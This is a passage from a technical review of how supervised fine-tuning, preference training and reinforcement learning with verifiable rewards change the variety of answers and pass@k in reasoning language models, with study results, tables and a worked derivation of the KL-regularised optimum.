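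The problem counts also do not fully match the published percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply about 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86. The direction of the result is clearer than its size, because pass@256 rose or stayed the same for all five models on all three benchmarks.

The models in these training experiments all had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and their results do not establish an upper limit for frontier systems, which solved major open mathematical problems in 2026.

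### Different wording, same approach

Pass@k counts the problems a model solves, regardless of method. A model that always uses algebra can get the same score as one that alternates between algebra and geometry. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how many different approaches a model uses across its correct solutions.

Lee and colleagues count two solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or view it from a different perspective. Rewriting an equation or explaining a step at greater length does not count. People who applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions agreed on 80% of them. GPT-5.2 matched the final human labels on 85%, so the researchers used it to sort larger numbers of solutions into groups.

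Common measures of variety did not reliably track differences in approach. Lee and colleagues reworded solutions without changing the approach, and by word-based and embedding-based measures, the reworded versions were often further apart than solutions that took different approaches. These measures could usually distinguish a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two from three.

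Lee and colleagues then trained two Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO and with three methods intended to preserve variety. DQO rewards distance between embeddings, and the two versions of DIVER reward variety in the text or in the equations. The table shows pass@32 on OlympiadBench and the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions to problems that can be solved in several ways.

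| Training | 3B, pass@32 | 3B, approaches | 7B, pass@32 | 7B, approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 60.3 | 2.30 | 66.5 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 64.4 | 1.79 | 71.7 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 63.9 | 1.85 | 66.2 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, text | 65.9 | 1.52 | 72.2 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 66.7 | 1.88 | 71.1 | 1.57 |

After GRPO training, both models solved more problems within 32 attempts but used fewer approaches. A higher pass@k therefore does not show that a model has kept its variety. The base models might have caught up if given more than 32 attempts.

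DIVER preserved the variety it was designed to reward, but the number of approaches still fell. About 81% of the increase in text variety during training came from the models writing solutions with the same approach in more varied ways.

Wu and colleagues found that, after training, ProRL's choice of each token was slightly less predictable, but its final answers were much more concentrated. This concentration is desirable when a problem has one correct answer, and ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%.

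Losing approaches matters more when someone wants several independent solutions. Lee and colleagues gave three models a fixed number of attempts and varied how many approaches the prompts asked for. Asking for more approaches led to better results, both when any correct attempt counted and when a vote or a scoring model chose the answer. In a separate test, training a model to try several approaches helped mainly on problems where it could carry out the alternatives successfully.

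The evidence for narrowing comes from fairly easy problems, because Lee and colleagues kept only those for which every version of the 3B model produced at least 16 correct solutions. The problems also came from the same collection as the training data. The number of approaches could change differently on harder or less familiar problems.

### Having an answer and giving it reliably

*Thinking to Recall* tests Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of factual questions, comparing pass@k with thinking on and off for up to 100 attempts. Every model scored higher with thinking on at every k. The gap often widened as attempts increased, and in some cases thinking nearly doubled pass@k.

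This is the opposite of the crossing that Yue and colleagues found, but the results do not conflict, because Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. Comparing two modes cannot show whether training removed any answers. It does show that writing out reasoning can make more correct answers available, at least for facts that are hard to recall.

Some of the benefit of reasoning does not depend on what the reasoning text contains. Researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. First-attempt accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated sentence. Real reasoning worked better, largely because it included related facts that helped the model reach the answer. When those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

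*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, from February 2026, separates two ways repeated answers can improve. Availability means at least one of several attempts is correct, and robustness means almost all of them are. The researchers collected eight answers per question and estimated how many questions would meet thresholds ranging from one correct answer in eight to nearly all eight. A question with three correct answers out of eight has an estimated 98% chance of at least one correct answer in another eight attempts, but less than a 1% chance of seven or more.

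In models with reasoning training, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, thinking made a correct answer more likely to appear at least once across repeated attempts (availability) and more likely to appear consistently (robustness). In three Gemma 3 models, which have no reasoning training, a chain-of-thought prompt improved availability but reduced robustness. The same kind of prompt modestly improved both measures in GPT-4.1, which also has no reasoning training.

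More varied answers could explain the Gemma result, because a model that tries a wider range of answers will find the right one more often, even if it doesn't give that answer consistently. Variety cannot explain the results for the models with reasoning training, because they also became more consistent. Reasoning training may account for the difference, but the model families also differ in size, data and other training, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

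## Where variety is lost during training

Comparing a model before and after RLVR shows the effect of only one stage of training. Many reasoning models first go through SFT and preference training, either of which could make their answers more alike. To find where variety is lost, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints from every later stage of its Olmo 3 models, and Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters.

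### Three routes from one base model

The checkpoints come from one base model and three training routes:

- The Think route leads to a reasoning model. In SFT, the model imitates about 2.3 million reasoning texts and answers from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then RLVR follow.
- The Instruct route leads to a model that answers directly. It starts from the Think model after SFT and gives it a second round of SFT, on examples without reasoning texts from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO and RLVR follow here too.
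- The RL-Zero route skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has six versions, which differ in their rewards and in the length of training.

Karouzos and colleagues had each model answer every prompt 16 times and measured variety as the average embedding distance among the 16 answers. The 15 tasks included summaries, programming, mathematics, instructions, stories and questions on contested topics. The table shows how much variety each stage added or removed, in percentage points of the base model's level.

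| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of the base model's variety while it was being trained to imitate its teacher models, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then slightly widened the range of meanings in its outputs, with the largest gain (11 points) on news summaries. In the Instruct model, RLVR reduced variety, with the largest drop (37 points) on the school word problems of GSM8K. The effect of a training stage therefore depends partly on the model's earlier training.

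The finished Think and Instruct models are almost equally narrow, and Think is slightly more varied on 11 of the 15 tasks. This counts against the idea that reasoning training narrows a model's answers more than ordinary training does. Karouzos and colleagues write in their abstract that Think models lose more variety overall, which is true after SFT but not at the end of training.

However, the Instruct route branches off from the Think route, so this comparison is not clean. The second round of SFT began with a model that had kept 38% of the base model's variety and ended with one that had 62%. That round therefore restored variety on average, although the table lists a loss of 38 points relative to the base model. A model trained to answer directly from the start might have kept a different amount of variety.

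Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the routes to the training data, since two teachers provide a narrower set of examples than many sources do. But the routes also differ in their starting point and in whether the examples contain reasoning, and nobody trained otherwise identical models with different numbers of teachers. The broader data also did not help everywhere, since after SFT the Instruct model was less varied than the Think model on instructions with format rules and on a set of real user requests. The Instruct model's larger loss of variety at the DPO stage may also be partly due to the preference data, which *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes as chosen to encourage concise responses.

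Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, provides more direct evidence that the examples matter. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a 3B model by SFT on one, two, four or eight solutions per problem. The share of all valid solutions that the model found in repeated attempts rose at each step, from 47% with one solution to 77% with eight. The training method stayed the same, so SFT can reduce variety more than necessary when the examples show too few solutions.

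### Fewer meanings in more varied words

The Vendi score, the effective number of different answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in both finished models. On GSM8K, it fell to 1.3 for Think, meaning that the 16 solutions were nearly the same in meaning.

Think's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's but more similar in meaning. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Stories come closest to "fewer but better" in this experiment. A language model judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The Instruct model had the same win rate and Vendi score, so neither change required reasoning.

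Another measure suggests that embeddings overstate the loss. Karouzos and colleagues used a separate model to judge whether pairs of answers implied or contradicted each other. A score near 0 means the answers imply each other, 1 is neutral, and a score above 1 means they contradict each other more often than not.

| Task | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
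| Contested topics | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| Real user requests | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| GSM8K | 1.08 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

On the three open-ended tasks, Think's answers contradicted each other about as much as the base model's did. Contradictions fell much more in mathematics, where agreement is often desirable. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining contradictions on contested topics reflected different points of view or just inconsistency.

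Human judgements are another reason to be careful with embedding scores. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate how similar 90 pairs of responses were in meaning. Embedding similarity correlated with these ratings at only 0.42, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches responses sentence by sentence. Embedding similarity did not correlate significantly with ratings of form, such as layout and length. Qiu, Hu and colleagues used different embedding models from Karouzos and colleagues, so the exact figures may not carry over. A 62% fall in embedding distance is too large to dismiss, but a reader would not necessarily find 62% less variety.

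### Reinforcement learning without imitation

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but this is not strong evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety. Their accuracy also changed little, so they had little opportunity to narrow. The base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems with one attempt, the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, and Think solved 93%.

One RL-Zero version improved greatly after longer training on programming. It passed the tests on about 67% of attempts at HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, while most other RL-Zero versions passed almost none. Variety among its correct programs, measured by an embedding model made for code, was 0.124, almost the same as Think's 0.126 and below the base model's 0.168. Successful reinforcement learning may therefore reduce the variety of correct answers about as much as imitation does, though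 this is only one model on one task.

Results from another model family also suggest that RL-Zero is not typical. Zhou and Li compared a Qwen2.5 7B base model with a version trained directly by RLVR, drawing 64 solutions per problem on six mathematics benchmarks. They measured variety in the working rather than the final answer, using the entropy of each solution's first calculation, which is higher when solutions begin in more ways. Training reduced this entropy by 30% and the share of solutions with a distinct sequence of calculations from 78% to 44%. Accuracy on one attempt rose from 38% to 51%, a much clearer gain than most RL-Zero models made on GSM8K.

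Zhou and Li also tested Olmo 3 7B checkpoints taken after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The entropy of the first calculation hardly changed, from 1.19 to 1.27 and then 1.14, while accuracy rose from 45% to 51% and then 61%. This agrees with the small changes that Karouzos and colleagues found in the Think model after SFT, and helps fill a gap in their study, which removed the reasoning texts before measuring anything. Zhou and Li did not test the Olmo base model, so their results cannot show whether SFT had already reduced the variety of the reasoning.

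### Removing the reasoning

A model that writes out reasoning might give uniform answers because the reasoning leads it to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each Think model's response, so the model went straight to its answer. If the reasoning caused the uniformity, the answers should have become more varied.

Accuracy fell on six of the eight tasks with checkable answers:

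| Task | Fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Instructions with format rules (IFEval) | 8 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 18 |
| Short programming problems (MBPP) | 20 |
| Algebra | 28 |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 32 |
| Geometry | 32 |

It changed little on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On CRUXEval, which involves predicting the output of a short program, it rose from 16% to 28%. The models had always reasoned in training, so part of the damage may come from the unfamiliar empty block rather than from the lack of reasoning.

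Karouzos and colleagues conclude that removing the reasoning did not restore variety on any task. They report a slight increase for stories, from 0.199 to 0.245, still far below the base model's 0.540. Their detailed results support their conclusion for most tasks but not for summaries.

| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning | Judge's win rate, with → without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
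| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% → 13% |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% → 50% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% → 74% |
| Average of the other 12 tasks | 0.313 | 0.118 | 0.118 | Not comparable |

Across the other 12 tasks, average variety was the same with and without reasoning. For summaries of Reddit posts, however, it almost returned to the base model's level. The summaries also became much worse, judged by how often a language model preferred them to a reference summary. Some of the added variety may therefore be variety among bad summaries. The study did not measure variety among good summaries alone, so it cannot show whether this is the case.

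Outside summarisation, the results suggest that training had already made the Think model's answers uniform, and that it gives similar answers whether or not it reasons first. Turning reasoning off in such a model would mostly reduce its accuracy.

### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

To separate removed errors from narrower correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the average embedding distance among all 16 answers (A) with that among only the correct ones (C). They did this on six tasks with checkable answers, using prompts with at least two correct answers. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

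share = (C before − C after) / (A before − A after)

For GSM8K, A falls by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think, and C falls by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. The share is 0.085 / 0.121, or 70%. The other 30% comes from having fewer mistakes. The table compares shares calculated this way with the published ones.

| Task | All answers, base → Think | Correct answers, base → Think | Calculated share | Published share |
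|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.051 | 0.135 → 0.050 | 70% | 57–64% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.062 | 0.119 → 0.059 | 71% | 57–64% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.122 | 0.145 → 0.091 | 71% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 65% | 38% |
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 95% | 83% |

The published share for HumanEval, the sixth task, is below 10%. Differences in averaging could explain most of the gaps between the last two columns, but the MBPP gap is large. For the Instruct model, the same calculation attributes 62% of the MBPP loss to correct answers and 38% to removed errors, so Karouzos and colleagues may have reported the wrong share. If so, correct answers account for most of the loss on every task except HumanEval.

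IFEval deserves the most attention because it comes closest of the six to an open question. A response counts as correct if it follows rules such as a word limit, but its content can otherwise vary freely. Almost all of the variety lost on IFEval was among correct responses, which is a drawback for someone who wants several different drafts.

The HumanEval result is less reliable than it looks because the base model solved only about 14% of the problems within 16 attempts. Its correct programs therefore come from a small and probably easy set of problems, while Think's come from nearly the whole benchmark. Easy problems often have one obvious solution, which could make the base model's correct programs look more alike than they would on the full set. The same bias could affect geometry, where the base model got about a fifth of its attempts right.

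### Majority voting and repeated attempts

Less variety also changes what a user gains from running a model several times. In majority voting, a program collects several answers and picks the most common one. With 16 answers per problem, this raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Think already solved 93% of the problems with one attempt, more than the base model solved with voting, so it had little room to improve.

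To control for accuracy, Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of algebra problems: the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics, and Think without reasoning. Voting added 15 points to the RL-Zero model's score and 7 points to Think's. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were also about twice as varied.

A vote counts only final answers, so the variety of the correct solutions may not be the direct cause. If a model is right 45% of the time, the vote will usually be right when the errors are spread over many different numbers, but usually wrong when the errors are all the same number. A model that approaches a problem in several ways is probably less likely to repeat one mistake, which would explain why varied correct solutions and varied errors go together.

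Voting lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA. Think's accuracy fell from 8.6% to 6.9%, because its most common answer was often the misconception the question was written to expose.

The number of problems solved within 16 attempts did not generally fall as answers became more alike. From the base model to Think, pass@16 rose from 76% to 79% on algebra, from 50% to 60% on geometry and from 54% to 58% on MBPP. It fell clearly only on TruthfulQA, from 29% to 19%. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out the crossings that Yue and colleagues found. But Think's answers became much more alike while it solved more problems, so a fall in embedding distance alone is weak evidence of lost ability.

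Among the finished models, the least varied was not always the worst at repeated attempts. On HumanEval, Instruct's answers were slightly less varied than Think's by embedding distance. Instruct solved fewer problems than Think with one attempt (81% versus 88%) but more with 16 (98% versus 96%).

### Longer imitation and pass@k

Karouzos and colleagues had only one checkpoint from the end of Think's SFT, so they could not see whether pass@16 had been higher partway through. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) tracked two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, during SFT as they made ten passes over 30,000 reworded mathematics problems with solutions. Pass@1 kept improving as training went on, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell.

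Solutions sampled from Gemma checkpoints, 100 per GSM8K problem, became more alike during training in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and embeddings. Success rates also moved towards the extremes, so that the model solved some problems almost every time and others almost never.

Their analysis shows why average accuracy can rise while pass@k falls. For two attempts, it gives

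pass@2 = 1 − (m² + v)

where m is the average failure rate and v is the variance of success rates across problems. Suppose an early checkpoint solves each of two problems on 50% of attempts. Then m is 0.5, v is 0, and pass@2 is 0.75. A later checkpoint always solves one problem and solves the other on 20% of attempts. Its pass@1 is higher, at 60%, but m is 0.4 and v is 0.16, so pass@2 falls to 0.68. For more than two attempts, Dang and colleagues derive a similar formula that gives an upper limit.

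Further reinforcement learning did not reliably restore the lost variety. In tests with Qwen on GSM8K, pass@k at larger k could keep falling while pass@1 improved. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent fall in pass@k after reinforcement learning, but tested at most ten attempts per problem.

SFT had a weaker effect in a setting closer to how current reasoning models are trained. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming, with answers from DeepSeek R1, and tested it on AIME 2024. Solutions still became less varied, but pass@16 and pass@32 kept rising, though more slowly than before. Training the smaller models for ten passes over a narrow set of school problems probably made their fall worse.

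Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) found in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate reasoning texts, increased the number of different correct solutions, while reinforcement learning reduced the number of different solutions, both correct and incorrect. They drew 256 solutions per problem from models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and grouped those with similar text.

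The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the large loss at SFT in Olmo 3. Matsutani and colleagues compared whole reasoning texts, which can vary greatly even when the final answers are alike. They also counted groups instead of averaging distances. A base model with 10 correct solutions out of 256 can have at most 10 different ones, while a trained model with 150 correct solutions can have up to 150, so some of the increase could come from higher accuracy. Higher accuracy cannot explain their result for reinforcement learning, which reduced the number of different correct solutions even as it improved accuracy.

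The amount of variety lost at SFT may also depend on model size, and Karouzos and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (ICML 2026) reports that SFT reduces the variety of meaning in answers more in larger models. The largest reasoning models could therefore lose more variety than Olmo 3 did.

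## Proposed explanations for fewer and better outputs

Short lists and repetitive answers may have different causes, because a model may lose variety during training but still write long lists, or may write short lists that differ from run to run.

Drafting and discarding items, along with learned habits of length and format, may explain how many items a model puts into one response. Sharpening by reinforcement learning and imitation of a few teachers may explain how much repeated responses differ, because both change the probabilities of whole responses.

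| Explanation | Items in one response | Differences among repeated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and discarding | Fewer than in the reasoning text | No direct prediction |
| Sharpening by reinforcement learning | No direct prediction | Smaller, because frequent correct answers gain most |
| Imitating a few teachers | About as many as in the teachers' examples | Smaller if the examples are alike |
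| Habits of length and format | As many as training showed or rewarded | No direct prediction |

### Drafting and discarding

One proposed explanation is that a model generates candidates in its reasoning text, compares them, and reports only the better ones. Haase and colleagues suggest this for their brainstorming results, but say only that the pattern "hints" at it. They inferred it from the number and originality of the ideas in the answers, not from the reasoning text.

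If they are right, the reasoning text should contain more candidates than the answer, and the candidates the model omits should be worse on average than the ones it keeps. Counting and scoring the candidates in both places would test this directly, because the answers alone cannot show how many a model drafted.

The size of the originality gain still allows a rough check of this explanation. Suppose the thinking version of Qwen 3 235B drafted 48 ideas, the average number the other version lists, and kept the best 30. If individual scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, deleting the 18 least original ideas would raise the mean by 0.30 points. The actual gain was 0.12, which the model could achieve if its judgements of the ideas had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the originality scores. However, this simple version does not explain why the gain was no larger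 for the prompts where the list shrank most. A longer draft could explain that, but the published counts are not enough to confirm it.

The chain-of-thought prompt in the same study did not raise originality. Under this prompt, the model had to consider the bottle's physical features and how someone might cut, melt or stack it before listing ideas. Like the other nine prompts, it also required the answer in JSON, a format for structured data, which left a model without a separate reasoning block little room to write a draft. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether drafting helps.

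#### Evidence from reasoning texts

Reasoning models consider more alternatives. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, some with reasoning training and some without. GPT-4o labelled the behaviours in 15,282 of their responses to text and image questions. The researchers then calculated each behaviour's "lift", which is accuracy when the behaviour is present minus accuracy when it is absent.

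| Behaviour | Share of responses, reasoning models | Share of responses, other models | Lift on text questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 point |
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 points |
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 points |
| Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning | Similar | Similar | +80 points |

Lift does not establish a cause, since a model may consider more alternatives when a question is hard. To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues also compared eight responses to the same question, using 250 mathematics problems and two 4B Qwen3 models, one with thinking and one without. In the thinking model, responses that considered alternatives were about 5 points more accurate than those that did not. Responses that corrected an earlier step were 27 points more accurate in the thinking model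 and 8 points more accurate in the other. Correcting earlier steps therefore seems to matter more than considering alternatives.

Discarding candidates helps only if the model judges them well, and the last row of the table shows little evidence that reasoning training improves judgement. On the MATH-500 problems, confidence matched the reasoning in 66% of responses from reasoning models and 68% of those from other models. The 80-point lift is probably too high, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling, which may have led it to mark confident wrong answers as overconfident.

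Reasoning models also recovered from mistakes more often on some tasks. When a response to a MATH-500 problem contained at least one reasoning failure, reasoning models still reached the right answer 41% of the time, compared with 18% for the other models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, reasoning models recovered less often than the others (11% versus 25%). These results fit a process that removes errors from a draft, but every question had one correct answer, and the labels record only whether a model considered alternatives, not how many.

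The open-ended game Little Alchemy 2 gives some evidence about exploration. Players combine elements to discover new ones, so each move requires choosing one combination from many. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) found that most models did worse than people, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was the exception. GPT-4o reasoned briefly before choosing, while DeepSeek's reasoning model repeatedly went over possible combinations and past trials.

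This resembles drafting many candidates and reporting one. But in the game, the benefit came from exploring more widely over many moves, rather than settling on a few favourites. Long deliberation was not enough, since o1 was an exception but DeepSeek's model, which also deliberates at length, was not.

Filtering also cannot explain all the gains in tasks with a definite set of answers. Thinking improved precision wherever researchers measured it, as filtering would, but Claude's shorter word lists in the Spelling Bee also contained more correct words. When researchers replaced Gemini's reasoning with repetitions of "Let me think.", which contain no candidates to filter, part of the accuracy gain remained.

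#### Why selection can cause repetition

Drafting and discarding can also make repeated responses more alike. For example, if a model can generate 100 equally probable ideas and reports one at random, two runs match 1% of the time. If it drafts ten at random and always reports the one it ranks highest, two runs match about 5% of the time, because it reports high-ranked ideas more often than the others.

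This could explain why research ideas became slightly better and slightly more alike when Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues turned reasoning on. It fits less well with the greater variety of ideas at high reasoning effort, unless longer drafts also include ideas that short ones don't.

### Sharpening by reinforcement learning

Sharpening means moving probability towards answers the model already favoured. To see whether reinforcement learning should do this, start with the quantity that it maximises. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives response y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model (usually the model before this training), and R(y) the reward. Many methods maximise

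J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its strength. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of the optimum. Because R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the two terms of J combine into

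J(π) = −β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)))

Now define a new distribution

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of all the numerators, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first part does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero. The best possible model is therefore π\*, whose probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled.

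Suppose a question has two correct answers, with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and one wrong answer, with a probability of 0.5. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β at 0.25, the multiplier for correct answers is exp(4), or about 54.6.

| Answer | Reference probability | Multiplier | Product | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | 0.4 | 54.6 | 21.8 | 0.79 |
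| Rarer correct answer | 0.1 | 54.6 | 5.5 | 0.20 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 98%, and the rarer correct answer becomes twice as probable as before. The more common correct answer is still four times as probable as the rarer one. At this optimum, repeated answers differ less only because the wrong answer has almost disappeared.

The same formula implies that the chance of solving a problem goes up whenever the reference model can solve it at all. With β at 0.25, a problem that the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts would be solved about 5% of the time. Pass@k would therefore rise at every k, so a perfectly optimised model would not have the losses that Yue and colleagues found at large k. However, the formula applies to the training questions and does not determine how the change carries over to new ones.

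#### Equal and unequal rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself is to blame for lost variety. They divide the optimum for one response by the optimum for another, which removes Z and leaves

log(π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β

If two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same whatever the value of β. An answer that starts out a million times less probable than another correct one stays that way. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every good answer to have a high probability. But "collapse" is a strong word for it, since training would only preserve an existing imbalance.

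Unequal rewards can cause a real collapse. If two answers start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with β at 0.001, a common value, the better-rewarded one is more than 10⁴³ times as probable at the optimum. On open questions, a reward model scores each response separately, so exact ties are unlikely. A tiny and perhaps meaningless difference in score between two stories would be enough to eliminate the lower-scoring one.

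Actual training stops well short of that optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on real user requests, using a reward model to score its answers, and then generated ten answers to each test prompt. The average number of distinct answers hardly changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. Embedding distance fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while variety in wording rose.

#### What removes the rarer answer

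The rarer correct answer remains in the worked example because the penalty is fairly strong and the optimisation is perfect. In practice, the penalty is usually weaker and the optimisation is imperfect.

Some methods drop the penalty. Dymetman points out that when the penalty's weight, β, is zero, a model that always gives the same correct answer gets the same reward as one that gives many different correct answers. Which kind of model results then depends on the details of training.

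A weak penalty can also be harmful if the model cannot reach the ideal distribution exactly. In Dymetman's example with three correct and two wrong responses, one imperfect model is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct responses almost ideally. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same response 88% of the time. The more varied model scores higher on the objective when the penalty weight β is above about 0.06. Below that, the more repetitive model scores higher because its five-point advantage in accuracy outweighs its lack of variety.

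The update rule adds a preference for answers that are already frequent. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified model that has one adjustable score per answer and no penalty. The log of the ratio between two answers then changes at the rate

p₁ × a₁ − p₂ × a₂

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, here its reward minus the average reward. In the worked example, both correct answers start with an advantage of 0.5. The common one gets an upward push of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the rarer one gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The common answer pulls ahead, which makes its next push larger still.

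The table compares the optimum with the result of following this rule from the same starting point until accuracy reaches 98%.

| | Common correct answer | Rarer correct answer | Wrong answer | Chance of seeing the rarer answer in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 81% |
| Optimum with β = 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 97% |
| Update rule without a penalty | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 51% |

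Accuracy is the same in the last two rows, but the rarer answer has become easier to find in one and much harder to find in the other. A KL penalty changes the objective and pulls the ratio back towards its starting value, so Sinha and colleagues go too far when they say collapse is inevitable whatever the regularisation.

Finite samples make the problem worse. If the model answers each question in groups of eight samples, a correct answer with a probability of 0.1 is missing from about 43% of the groups. Updates from those groups can reward only the common correct answer, and the rarer one is missing more often as its probability falls.

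GX-Chen and colleagues observed such a collapse in a simple task. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both numbers equally if the format was right. Across several penalty strengths and random starts, all but one of the ordinary runs eventually gave only one number. Most settled on 1, which the model already preferred, so some presumably settled on 2. The optimal policy would never reverse the model's original preference, so chance during training must have contributed.

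Researchers disagree about which part of training is most at fault. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports that GRPO rarely reinforces improbable correct solutions, but attributes this to the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters) rather than the objective. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) focus on the KL penalty and argue that researchers have neglected alternatives to its usual form. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the common version of this argument. They say that a flexible model can match a varied target under the usual form, and that switching the direction of KL does not guarantee variety.

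Evidence from training with only rewards or only penalties supports the explanation based on frequent successes. According to earlier research that *CoRPO* (2025) reviews, reinforcing only correct attempts reduces variety, while penalising only wrong ones improves pass@k for all values of k. In the simplified model, lowering the score of the wrong answer leaves the ratio of the two correct answers at four to one.

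#### Entropy and accuracy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how this concentration develops. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, by default without a KL penalty, and tracked each model's entropy, here the average uncertainty in its choice of the next token.

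Entropy fell sharply at the start in every run and then continued towards zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The relation between accuracy R and entropy H closely followed

R = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the data. For instance, if a is 0.1 and b is 0.6, accuracy is 33% at an entropy of 1, 44% at 0.5, and 50% at zero. Accuracy then cannot go any higher, because there is no entropy left to lose. Using only the first 36 steps, Cui and colleagues predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

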